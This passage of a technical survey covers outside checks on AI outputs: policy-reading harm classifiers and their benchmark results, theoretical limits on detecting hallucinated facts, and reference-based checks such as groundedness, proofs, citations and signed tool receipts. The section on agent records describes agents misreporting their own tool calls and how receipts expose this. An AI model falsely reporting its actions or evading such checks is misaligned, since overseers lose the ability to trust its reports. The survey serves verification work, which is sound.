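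In the same report, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was tested without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. It answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% wrongly. Recalling a fact is harder than recognising a false one, so these figures don't measure how well the model would check claims. But they show that a model can apply written rules about as well as a leading general model while knowing the answers to few of these factual questions.

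*SafePyramid* gives more recent results for policy-reading classifiers. Each of its 1,000 conversations comes with three policies, and for each policy a model must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. The first policy consists of separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user has mentioned a certain purpose. The third rewrites everything using invented concepts, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The best model, GPT-5.5, named the exact set in 54.0% of cases under the first policy, 35.3% under the second and 12.9% under the third.

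Those numbers understate how accurately the models judge individual rules. A policy in *SafePyramid* contains about twenty rules on average, and one mistake makes the whole result wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get all twenty right in 54% of cases. On the same assumption, the 12.9% result would correspond to about 90% accuracy per rule. An operator that only wants to know whether to block an answer doesn't need every rule judged correctly. Still, the decline suggests that these models rely partly on what they learned about harm in training, and do less well when a policy departs from it.

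Reading the policy also takes time. *LPG* (2026) notes that such a classifier must work through a potentially long document, find the clauses that apply and reach a verdict on them. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. Like Anthropic, it runs small, fast classifiers first to reduce the computation needed. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

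### Moving a classifier to another generator

People who say a harm classifier generalises may mean that it works with a different generator, can apply a different policy, or recognises a kind of harm missing from its training examples. Evidence that it does one of these is weak evidence that it does the others.

The easiest way to reuse a harm classifier is with a different generator. A threat reads the same whichever model wrote it, and a classifier that reads only text needs no connection to that model. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the later system by Cunningham and colleagues, the external classifiers also guard models other than the ones they were built from. All of these are Anthropic models, so the tests don't show how well the classifiers would work with another company's generator.

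A probe doesn't transfer in this way, because its weights fit the activations of one particular model. However, Sharma and colleagues note that developers can use the labelled examples to train other kinds of safeguard, including probes. A developer who replaces the generator may therefore be able to train a new probe without collecting new examples.

### One policy, two tests

Classifiers that apply the same policy can differ widely in accuracy. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones, with an F1 score of 0.939. GPT-4, prompted with the same list of hazards, wrongly flagged 15.2% of safe answers and had an F1 score of 0.805.

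The Llama Guard 4 documentation reports much lower figures. On English text, the newer model caught 69% of violations and wrongly flagged 11% of safe answers. It still did better than Llama Guard 3 on the same test. The documentation lists its recall as 4 points higher and its false positive rate as 3 points lower, so Llama Guard 3 must have caught about 65% and wrongly flagged about 14%.

The same model's recall thus fell from 93% to about 65% between two of Meta's tests, both of which used English answers and the same list of hazards. The later test weighted each category equally, which could lower the average if the classifier does badly on rare categories, and its examples may also have been harder. The drop is difficult to explain further because NVIDIA lists the collection and labelling of the test data as undisclosed. In the seven other languages that Llama Guard supports, Llama Guard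 4 caught only 43% of violations on average.

A developer choosing a classifier should therefore give little weight to a single accuracy figure from the company that made it. Testing the classifier on a few hundred labelled conversations from the developer's own product would probably be more informative.

### Moving to another policy

Companies also avoid comparing their classifiers with one another. Meta left competitors' classifiers out of the Llama Guard 4 results because they follow different policies, and Meta expects any classifier to do best on a test that matches its own policy.

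Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, give figures on how much the match matters. They trained small classifiers on three public sets of labelled prompts and tested each on all three. The table gives F1 for their baseline, a plain classifier with 304 million parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
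|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ToxicChat | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

On every test, the classifier trained on matching data did best, by 6 to 21 points. The others still did reasonably well, which means much of what they had learned carried over. The three sets differ in both their prompts and their rules, and the table doesn't show how much each difference matters.

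In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, from one that permits nearly everything to one that forbids any physical intimacy. A picture of a couple embracing, for example, is safe by ordinary standards but breaks the strictest policy. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the policy. Existing image classifiers did well under the policy they had learned, but their performance collapsed under unfamiliar ones. Some also became worse at following instructions in general, which suggests that they had learned a fixed set of verdicts rather than how to apply a rule.

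Classifiers that read a policy at run time are meant to solve this problem. The *SafePyramid* results suggest that they handle ordinary rules much better than strange ones.

### New domains and new kinds of harm

Kang and colleagues tested classifiers on a much wider range of rules. They took more than 150 published policies from eight domains, including finance, law and social media, and had language models write over 100,000 examples. Each violation had a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

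Accuracy varied widely by topic. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.82 on cybersecurity but 0.14 on code generation. The smaller of IBM's two Granite Guardian classifiers reached 0.90 on finance and 0.64 on code. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all 19 classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

Some of the low scores reflect mismatched policies more than a failure to learn. Microsoft's Azure service scored 0.00 on finance, but none of its four categories covers financial crime. It would therefore not protect a bank against fraud.

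Half of the examples were violations, so flagging everything would give an F1 score of 0.67, and guessing at random would give about 0.50. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.46 and 0.52 and caught about half of the violations in every domain. Its average was higher than the larger version's, which Kang and colleagues cite as a sign that a small classifier can outperform a larger one. A simpler explanation is that the small version was close to guessing on these examples, while the larger one missed most violations in several domains.

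Llama Guard's coverage has grown over successive versions. On Instagram's rules, F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth, and the average over 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. Khan and colleagues had attributed a similar jump in flagged requests for false news to Meta's new defamation category. Both results suggest that classifiers handle a new kind of harm mainly after developers add it to the policy and the training data. Adding new categories may make a classifier somewhat worse at older ones. F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

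Classifiers can also miss a familiar harm when it appears in an unfamiliar format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. A leak of private data might appear there as one command in a long log. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.07 on these records, and scores of 0.13 and 0.60 on two tests with policies it had not seen.

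Further training fixed much of this weakness. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and had a model rewrite them as conversations and agent records, alongside the original prompts and answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a very small classifier whose F1 on agent records was 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its F1 to 0.47. Additional training, which encouraged the model to treat all versions of a case alike and corrected its overconfidence, raised it to 0.66, about the same as GPT-5.2. Its scores on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed.

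The classifier had evidently learned something about harm that a modest number of examples could extend to new formats. But Pham and colleagues don't expect their model to work reliably on entirely new areas of harm that the 1,000 cases don't cover.

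## Why arbitrary facts are hard to learn from examples

Pham and colleagues' thousand labelled safety cases helped a classifier judge new cases, but a factuality checker trained on a thousand labelled birthdays would learn only those birthdays. Premise 3 depends on this difference.

### A million birthdays

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 365 days of the year are equally likely, a birthday contains log2(365), or about 8.5 bits. The birthdays of a million people therefore take about 8.5 million bits to store. No rule can shorten the list, because one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. A checker that has learned 900,000 of the birthdays still has to guess the other 100,000.

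Labels on false claims help even less. If a checker learns that someone was not born on 3 May, 364 dates remain. Finding one person's birthday this way would take about 183 labels on average.

A three-page content policy has perhaps 9,000 characters, or 72,000 bits at 8 bits per character. That is less than a hundredth of the size of the birthday list. Applying the policy also requires a good command of language, but developers usually build a harm classifier from a model that already has it. What the classifier learns from one example also helps it with others, as with shoplifting advice.

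Learning theorists measure this difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of items that a family of rules can label in every possible combination. Kalai and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that learning a rule from a family with a high dimension may take prohibitively many examples. If a checker has to judge one birthday claim about each of a million people, any combination of true and false is possible, so the dimension is a million. An operator that chooses which of twenty fixed rules to enforce has only 2^20 possible policies, which limits the dimension to 20. Real policies are less simple, because a classifier also has to learn where each rule's boundary lies.

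### Facts that occur once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often a language model can be expected to invent facts of this arbitrary kind. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Knowing what other people had for lunch doesn't help determine whether the post is true. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is accurate and contains at most one such fact.

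Suppose the training data consists of 10,000 of these posts, and 2,000 of them mention a lunch that appears in no other post. If someone removes a post at random, there is a 20% chance that its lunch doesn't appear in the remaining posts. So about 20% of future posts should mention a lunch that isn't in the data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

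The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model generates each group of statements about as often as that group appears in real text. Since 20% of the lunches in real text are new, about 20% of the lunches the model writes about must be new too. But it has no way to distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from those that didn't, and far more possible lunches didn't happen than did, so nearly all its statements about new lunches will be false.

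Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

In this formula, n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The last term is 0.07 for 10,000 posts but negligible for the huge collections developers use. F/H is also tiny for many kinds of fact, which leaves M and the miscalibration.

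In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The gap between 50% and 100% is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

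In another experiment, models were deliberately made worse calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This shifted probability towards facts the models had learned well and cut hallucinations by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups.

A developer might hope to solve the whole problem by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this isn't enough if the model keeps making new statements. They call the probability of a statement absent from the training data the innovation rate. Let U be the number of possible statements absent from the data and K the largest number of statements that can be true. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then

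expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/U).

For the birthdays of people who don't appear in the data, K/U is 1/365, so about 99.7% of the model's new statements should be false. The model will nearly always be wrong, whether it spreads its guesses over many dates or puts them all on one. Adding data may leave it with fewer new statements to make, but doesn't much change the fraction that are false.

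The result depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework counts a statement as true only if the source contains it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a correct sum. The result therefore applies much better to arbitrary facts such as birthdays than to arithmetic.

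### Is this statement valid?

These bounds apply to models that write statements, whereas a factuality checker only has to judge them. Kalai and colleagues connect the two tasks through a test they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label each statement as valid or an error. Half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

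Any generator can serve as this classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

On the left, err is the probability that the generator produces an error. On the right, err_IIV is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the generator gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

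For example, a generator that has no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors, so the classifier accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364. It rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The generator's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, so the bound is almost exact here.

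Kalai and colleagues also extend the result on facts that occur once to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If s is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with a real answer, and N is the number of examples, then for birthdays

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99% probability. Suppose s is 20%, the generator is perfectly calibrated and N is 100 million. The error rate must then be at least 18.0%. They also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% on the same figures. With only a million examples, the lower bound falls to about 8%, so the theorem is informative mainly for large datasets.

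For example, Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his birthday, and asked it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The inequality implies that a generator makes many errors if its own probabilities separate truth from falsehood badly, but not that every checker must fail. If a well-calibrated generator errs 10% of the time, its probabilities can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid with an error rate of little more than 5%, provided that errors far outnumber valid statements. However, that classifier is tested on random falsehoods, whereas a checker in a product has to catch the falsehoods that a generator actually writes, which tend to be those it rates as likely. If a generator has wrongly learned that someone was born on 3 May, it will state that date, and a checker based on its probabilities will accept it.

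A separate checker trained on other data might have learned the right date. But if the date is in neither model's training data, the checker has to guess too, for the same reason it would have to guess between two biographies of the botanist.

### Detecting hallucinations in the limit

The results so far depend on probabilities. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could succeed even with unlimited data and computing power. They use a theory in which a "language" is a set of statements. Let K be the set of all true statements and G the set of statements that a generator can produce. The generator hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

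The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is K. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate or to G. After each example, it must say whether the generator hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdict becomes correct after some finite number of examples and stays correct. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to a growing sequence of examples, not physical time.

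Suppose, for example, that the generator can produce every whole number, and that the true statements are either all the whole numbers or some finite set of them. The detector isn't told which. An opponent shows it the number 1 repeatedly. If 1 is the only true statement, the generator hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually flag it. The opponent then adds the number 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector flags the generator again, then adds 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every whole number appears, so the generator was right all along, yet the detector has flagged it infinitely many times. If the detector ever stops flagging the generator, the opponent stops adding numbers, and the detector is wrong about a finite set.

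Learning from true examples is difficult because they never rule out a candidate that is too large. The same problem affects language identification, where a learner must work out which language its examples come from. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible in general from correct examples alone. Dana Angluin later established the exact condition under which it is possible, which few collections of languages meet.

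Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections where identification is possible. A learner that can identify K can check the generator's statements against it one by one. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify K. It first discards the candidates that don't fit the examples, then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a generator's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that are too large, and the learner picks the first one on the list that has not been discarded or flagged.

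One of their illustrations seems to be mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. They state that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest multiple of any number is the number itself, so a learner that always guesses the smallest number it has received will be right as soon as the correct number appears.

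Adding examples labelled false reverses the result. If the detector receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false, it can succeed for any countable collection, meaning one that can be arranged in a numbered list. In the proof, the detector keeps every statement labelled false and flags the generator if any of them is among its possible outputs.

This detector looks claims up without learning any pattern. For a million people, there are 365 million possible birthday claims. If the generator gets one birthday wrong, the detector can catch the error only after receiving the label for that claim, which could be the last of the 365 million. A better detector could use the fact that each person has only one birthday, but it would still need information about every person. Success "in the limit" means success after some finite number of labels, which could be a thousand or a trillion.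 Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a reliable detector needs.

### The same impossibility for harm

The impossibility proof doesn't show that factuality checking is harder than moderation, because it never uses the meaning of "true". The proof also applies if K is the set of acceptable posts. A classifier trained only on acceptable posts can't distinguish an unfamiliar kind of post that is forbidden from one that is just rare.

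*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) proves that no method can always identify the safe language, even when the learner receives harmful examples. The learner gets labelled strings from a language K and a harmful language H, and the safe language is everything in K that is not in H. Every method can fail because some strings may belong to neither language and so never appear. Karbasi and colleagues' detector eventually receives a label for every string. The two results differ because of the labels, not because one concerns harm and the other truth.

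Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove that generating only safe text is at least as hard as language identification. Safe generation becomes possible if, for example, every pairing of candidate languages leaves infinitely many safe strings.

Yet developers do build useful harm classifiers. These theorems assume an opponent who chooses the languages and the order of the examples to defeat the learner, and they require the learner to eventually stop making mistakes. No such opponent writes the rules in an operator's three-page policy, and the operator can tolerate some errors. The impossibility results therefore can't explain why moderation is easier in practice. The more important factors are how far each label generalises and how much it costs.

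### What one label is worth

Harmful examples take little work to label if a model writes them on request, as Anthropic's model did. False statements are just as easy to produce once a developer has a true one, for example by changing the date in a correct biography. Finding the true statement takes more work. For the botanist, someone may have to find a birth record, and the resulting label covers only her.

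Facts can also change without the checker's developer knowing. If a training example labels a statement naming a company's chief executive as true, that label becomes outdated when she resigns. A harm policy can change too, but the operator makes the change and so knows when to retrain the harm classifier.

Labeling harm is also difficult, because people disagree about the labels and judging advice on chemical weapons takes expertise. Some policies also contain arbitrary facts. A classifier can't work out from a chemical's name alone whether a government restricts it, so it has to learn the list. Training on one kind of harm also doesn't reliably prepare a classifier for another, as the tests of Llama Guard on new categories suggest. The difference between harm classifiers and factuality checkers is largely one of scale. Llama Guard's short list of categories covers an unlimited number of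 possible messages, while a factuality checker needs a separate fact for each of a million people.

### Regular facts

Premise 3 is too strong if it covers facts in general. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out after learning the rules of arithmetic. They see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. A checker trained on some labeled arithmetic statements could therefore learn to judge new ones.

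A model can predict even someone's lunches from a few posts if that person eats the same sandwich in the same café every day. Kalai and Vempala exclude these "predictable eaters" from their theorem and expect models to hallucinate less in a world with many of them.

Kalai and colleagues contrast birthdays with spelling, which good models learn well from examples, and with counting letters, which some models do badly even though the task follows a simple rule. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. V3 needed a better method for counting letters, and more facts would not have helped it.

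Many facts are only partly arbitrary. The exact birthday of a nineteenth-century botanist is arbitrary, but her year of birth can't be 1951. A checker can learn enough of these constraints to reject absurd claims. But the generator has probably learned the same constraints from similar text, so most of its false claims will satisfy them. A checker that relies on plausibility will do worst on hallucinations, which are false but plausible.

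How often a fact appears in training data also matters. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, but it appears so often that large models seldom get it wrong, and a checker built from such a model may have memorized it. Publication titles also tend to appear many times, in reference lists, indexes and CVs, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented titles are not statistically inevitable. Models have often invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for facts that are arbitrary and rare.

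### Making hallucinations rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but statistically negligible*, object that impossibility results can sound worse than they are. They accept that for some choices of correct answers, every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. If someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million.

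They prove that a training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough correct training examples and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Like Karbasi and colleagues' positive result, the proof relies on memorisation. The method stores the answer to every short input it has received and returns an empty answer to anything else. Long inputs are rare, so failing on them adds little to the error rate.

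The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. One of Suzuki and colleagues' examples, "What is language?", has 17 characters. With an alphabet of only 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10^24 strings of that length. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method avoids this exponential growth without assuming more about language or the correct answers. They don't think real models need so much data, because real language has structure that a model can use. That is true for facts that follow patterns, but birthdays have almost no structure to use.

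A model can also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is useful only for questions that its database or calculator covers. A checker built the same way would return "unverifiable" for every claim outside its database, including true ones.

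The database can be small. The 8.5 million bits for a million birthdays come to about one megabyte, less than many phone photos. A developer who has the list can look up each claim instead of training a classifier on birthdays.

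## Checking truth against a reference fixed in advance

Once a developer has the list of birthdays, a separate service can check birthday claims about as easily as it checks for threats. The same is true of a claim about the botanist's birth date, because a checker that has her birth record just compares two dates. Cases like these, where a reference fixed in advance settles the question, are the main exceptions to the argument that factuality is hard to check from outside. The reference can be the rules of logic, a set of tests, a record of events or a document that someone supplies.

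### How a groundedness check works

A groundedness check takes an answer and one or more documents. It splits the answer into statements and uses a model to check whether the documents support each one. Microsoft trained its model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text entails a claim, refutes it or does neither. The check then combines the results into a score or a list of unsupported passages.

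Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives an example of checking claims against two short texts about the film *Titanic*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving the generator retrieved documents to draw on.) The service treats each sentence as one claim. It skips "Here is what I found", which states no fact, and finds support for a sentence naming James Cameron as director. It finds no support for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", because only half of it is right. An answer containing only the Cameron and Pitt sentences scores 0.54, roughly the share of its claims that the texts support.

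Scoring a long answer in pieces helps because a single overall score can miss a false detail. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested HHEM, a small classifier that compares a text with a source. It classified 76.9% of short answers correctly but only 55.8% of summaries, and it caught 32.2% of the summaries that contained a hallucination. HHEM gave each summary a single score, and the many correct sentences kept that score high. It caught more hallucinations when the researchers scored smaller segments and flagged a summary if any segment scored low.

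Splitting an answer into sentences doesn't completely solve the problem. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) uses questions about a retailer's staff handbook, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. In one case, the handbook gives opening hours of 9 to 5, seven days a week, and the partly correct answer gives the right hours but only from Monday to Friday. Every method tested could separate correct answers from wrong ones with an F1 of at least 0.89, but the best F1 for separating correct from partly correct answers was 0.81. The partly correct answer about opening hours is a single sentence, so a checker that splits by sentence still has to detect that half of it is false.

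### What three cloud services require

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer harm filters and groundedness checks. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), Microsoft's *QuickStart* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describe the harm filters. Apart from account details and settings, the services need the following inputs.

| Provider | Harm filter | Groundedness check |
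|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Text, marked as input or output | Answer, user's question, and a source of up to 100,000 characters |
| Microsoft | Text | Answer and source (question optional) |
| Google | Prompt or answer | Answer and up to 200 reference passages |

Unlike the harm filters, the groundedness checks all need a source. Microsoft marks the source as a required field in its request format.

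In other respects, the groundedness checks are nearly as easy to add as the filters. They don't depend on a particular generator, and Google Cloud's even accepts text written by a person. Google designed its check to take less than half a second. OpenAI's hallucination check takes a median of 7.1 seconds, and it may be slower partly because it also has to search a document store.

The main obstacle to an external factuality check is therefore the missing reference, not any special difficulty that truth poses for a separate service. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study with a similar result, in which models had to choose among several ratings of a claim's accuracy. Using only their stored knowledge, they had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the ratings. They still performed poorly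 with advanced reasoning and web search, and the researchers found that high-quality, curated evidence was the key to doing better. Someone has to curate that evidence, which adds to the work the check requires.

### Accuracy with the document in hand

Models make many of the errors that groundedness checks are meant to catch. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when summarising a supplied document. The rates for the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

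The checkers make many mistakes too. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* combines eleven datasets in which each item has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. Its score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing gives 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore, their own company's checker, on all 29,320 test claims. It scored 79.5%, level with the best system on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026, a single model called nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore queries up to three models about each claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, it scored 80.0%, while one of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% on its own, a difference small enough to be chance. The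 two cheaper models accepted about 89% of supported claims but also let through about 33% of unsupported ones.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the material. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on one dataset but 60.0% on ExpertQA. The six best systems on the leaderboard all scored between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA, so doubtful labels may partly explain the low scores.

### Wrong, outdated and incomplete documents

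A groundedness check is unreliable when its source document is wrong or out of date. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an optional feature that rewrites unsupported text to match the source. In one example, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The only source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024, so the feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%" and omits the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the feature has replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. The Decoder reports that the company promises better consistency with the sources but not perfect accuracy.

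An incomplete document causes false alarms because it can fail to support true claims. In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiment, most true claims lacked support. AWS treats any new information in an answer as ungrounded, and the basic tier of its check lowers the score even for reasonable inferences. A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by treating "refuted" and "neither" differently, for example by blocking claims the document contradicts and only labelling those it doesn't cover.

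A reference's support for an answer is better evidence that the answer is true when the reference's author controls the facts. AWS illustrates its check with a bank's list of charges, which includes a $10 monthly fee for a checking account and 23.99% for late credit card payments. The bank sets these charges, so an up-to-date list comes close to settling what is true, much as an operator settles a moderation rule by writing it down. The check can then catch real mistakes, such as an answer that gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. A leaflet from the same bank on the history of money couldn't settle the facts in this way, because the bank doesn't control that history.

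### Proofs and program tests

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require any document about the world. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take years, but the kernel can check it automatically, and nobody has to trust its author. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, unless the kernel has a bug or the author has added an extra axiom.

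A formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They write in Lean that for every even n above 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns 0 if the result would be negative, so 4 − 7 is 0. Any two primes that add up to n or more therefore satisfy the equation. A short proof would pass Lean's kernel but establish nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who understands the conjecture has to read the formal statement to catch the mistake.

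The same gap appears when developers turn ordinary language into formal rules. Amazon offers a check that translates a document, such as a company's leave policy, into logical rules and tests answers against them. If the translation is inaccurate, the verdict can be wrong even when the logic is flawless.

Program tests give a weaker guarantee than proofs. A developer runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gets 1900 wrong. Passing shows only that the code gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs, and whoever wrote the tests may have got those expected outputs wrong. Even so, developers also use tests and proof checkers to reward models in training, because both give clear results with little compute.

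### Citations

The reference for checking a citation is a catalogue of published works or court decisions. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content as of November 2026. In one of them, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious, and the court sanctioned three attorneys. Looking up each citation before filing would probably have exposed the fictitious ones.

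A match shows that the catalogue contains the work. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the catalogue may be incomplete or the citation may contain a typing error.

A real work may also fail to support the claim attached to it. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited an attorney with an appellate decision. The attorney had written about the decision but never litigated the case, so a lookup would have found the case and missed the error. Catching that kind of error takes a second step, a groundedness check, in which a checker fetches the relevant text and tests whether it supports the claim. That check has its own error rate. In September 2026, the US appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

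### Records of what an agent did

AI agents also make claims about their own actions. An agent might report that it searched a user's inbox and found three emails from Alice. The sentence doesn't show whether the search took place, but the software that runs the agent's tools can record it.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as senders' names, and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened. The published formula for the signature leaves out the number of results, although Basu writes that the signature protects it, so a developer who copies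 the design should add that number.

The system compares the agent's claims with the receipts in less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Basu tested it on 1,800 simulated answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Since the system can always detect a missing receipt, many of the misses presumably occurred when it matched ordinary sentences to receipts. That step relies partly on the agent to label the source of each claim.

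A receipt shows what a tool returned, but not that the tool searched the whole inbox or that Alice is worried about the deadline she mentioned. The method also needs access to the software that runs the tools, so it isn't strictly an external check. When an agent's tool calls are inaccessible, Basu instead fetches the web pages the agent cites and repeats its calculations. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds and caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

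Checking whether an agent achieved what the user wanted is harder, because a log of clicks doesn't define success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and gets it through another. Of two earlier automatic judges that rely on screenshots of the agent's work, one accepted at least 45% of failed attempts as successes and the other at least 22%. Rosset and colleagues' judge reduced this to between 1% and 8%, though it runs on a newer model, which may explain part of the improvement. It writes its criteria for success from the task alone, before it receives a record of the attempt. When a model wrote and applied the criteria in a single step, it tailored them to what the agent had done.

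## Checking open-ended claims by searching for evidence

People ask a general chatbot about almost anything, so its developer can't prepare a reference, such as a price list or a catalogue, for checking every answer. Instead, a checker can split the finished answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. This method needs nothing from the generator except its text.

### One biography, step by step

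Suppose a generator writes this about the botanist: "Anna Berg was a Swedish botanist, born on 3 May 1854. She taught at a girls' school in Uppsala and published a book on alpine mosses in 1889. Her drawings are a joy to look at."

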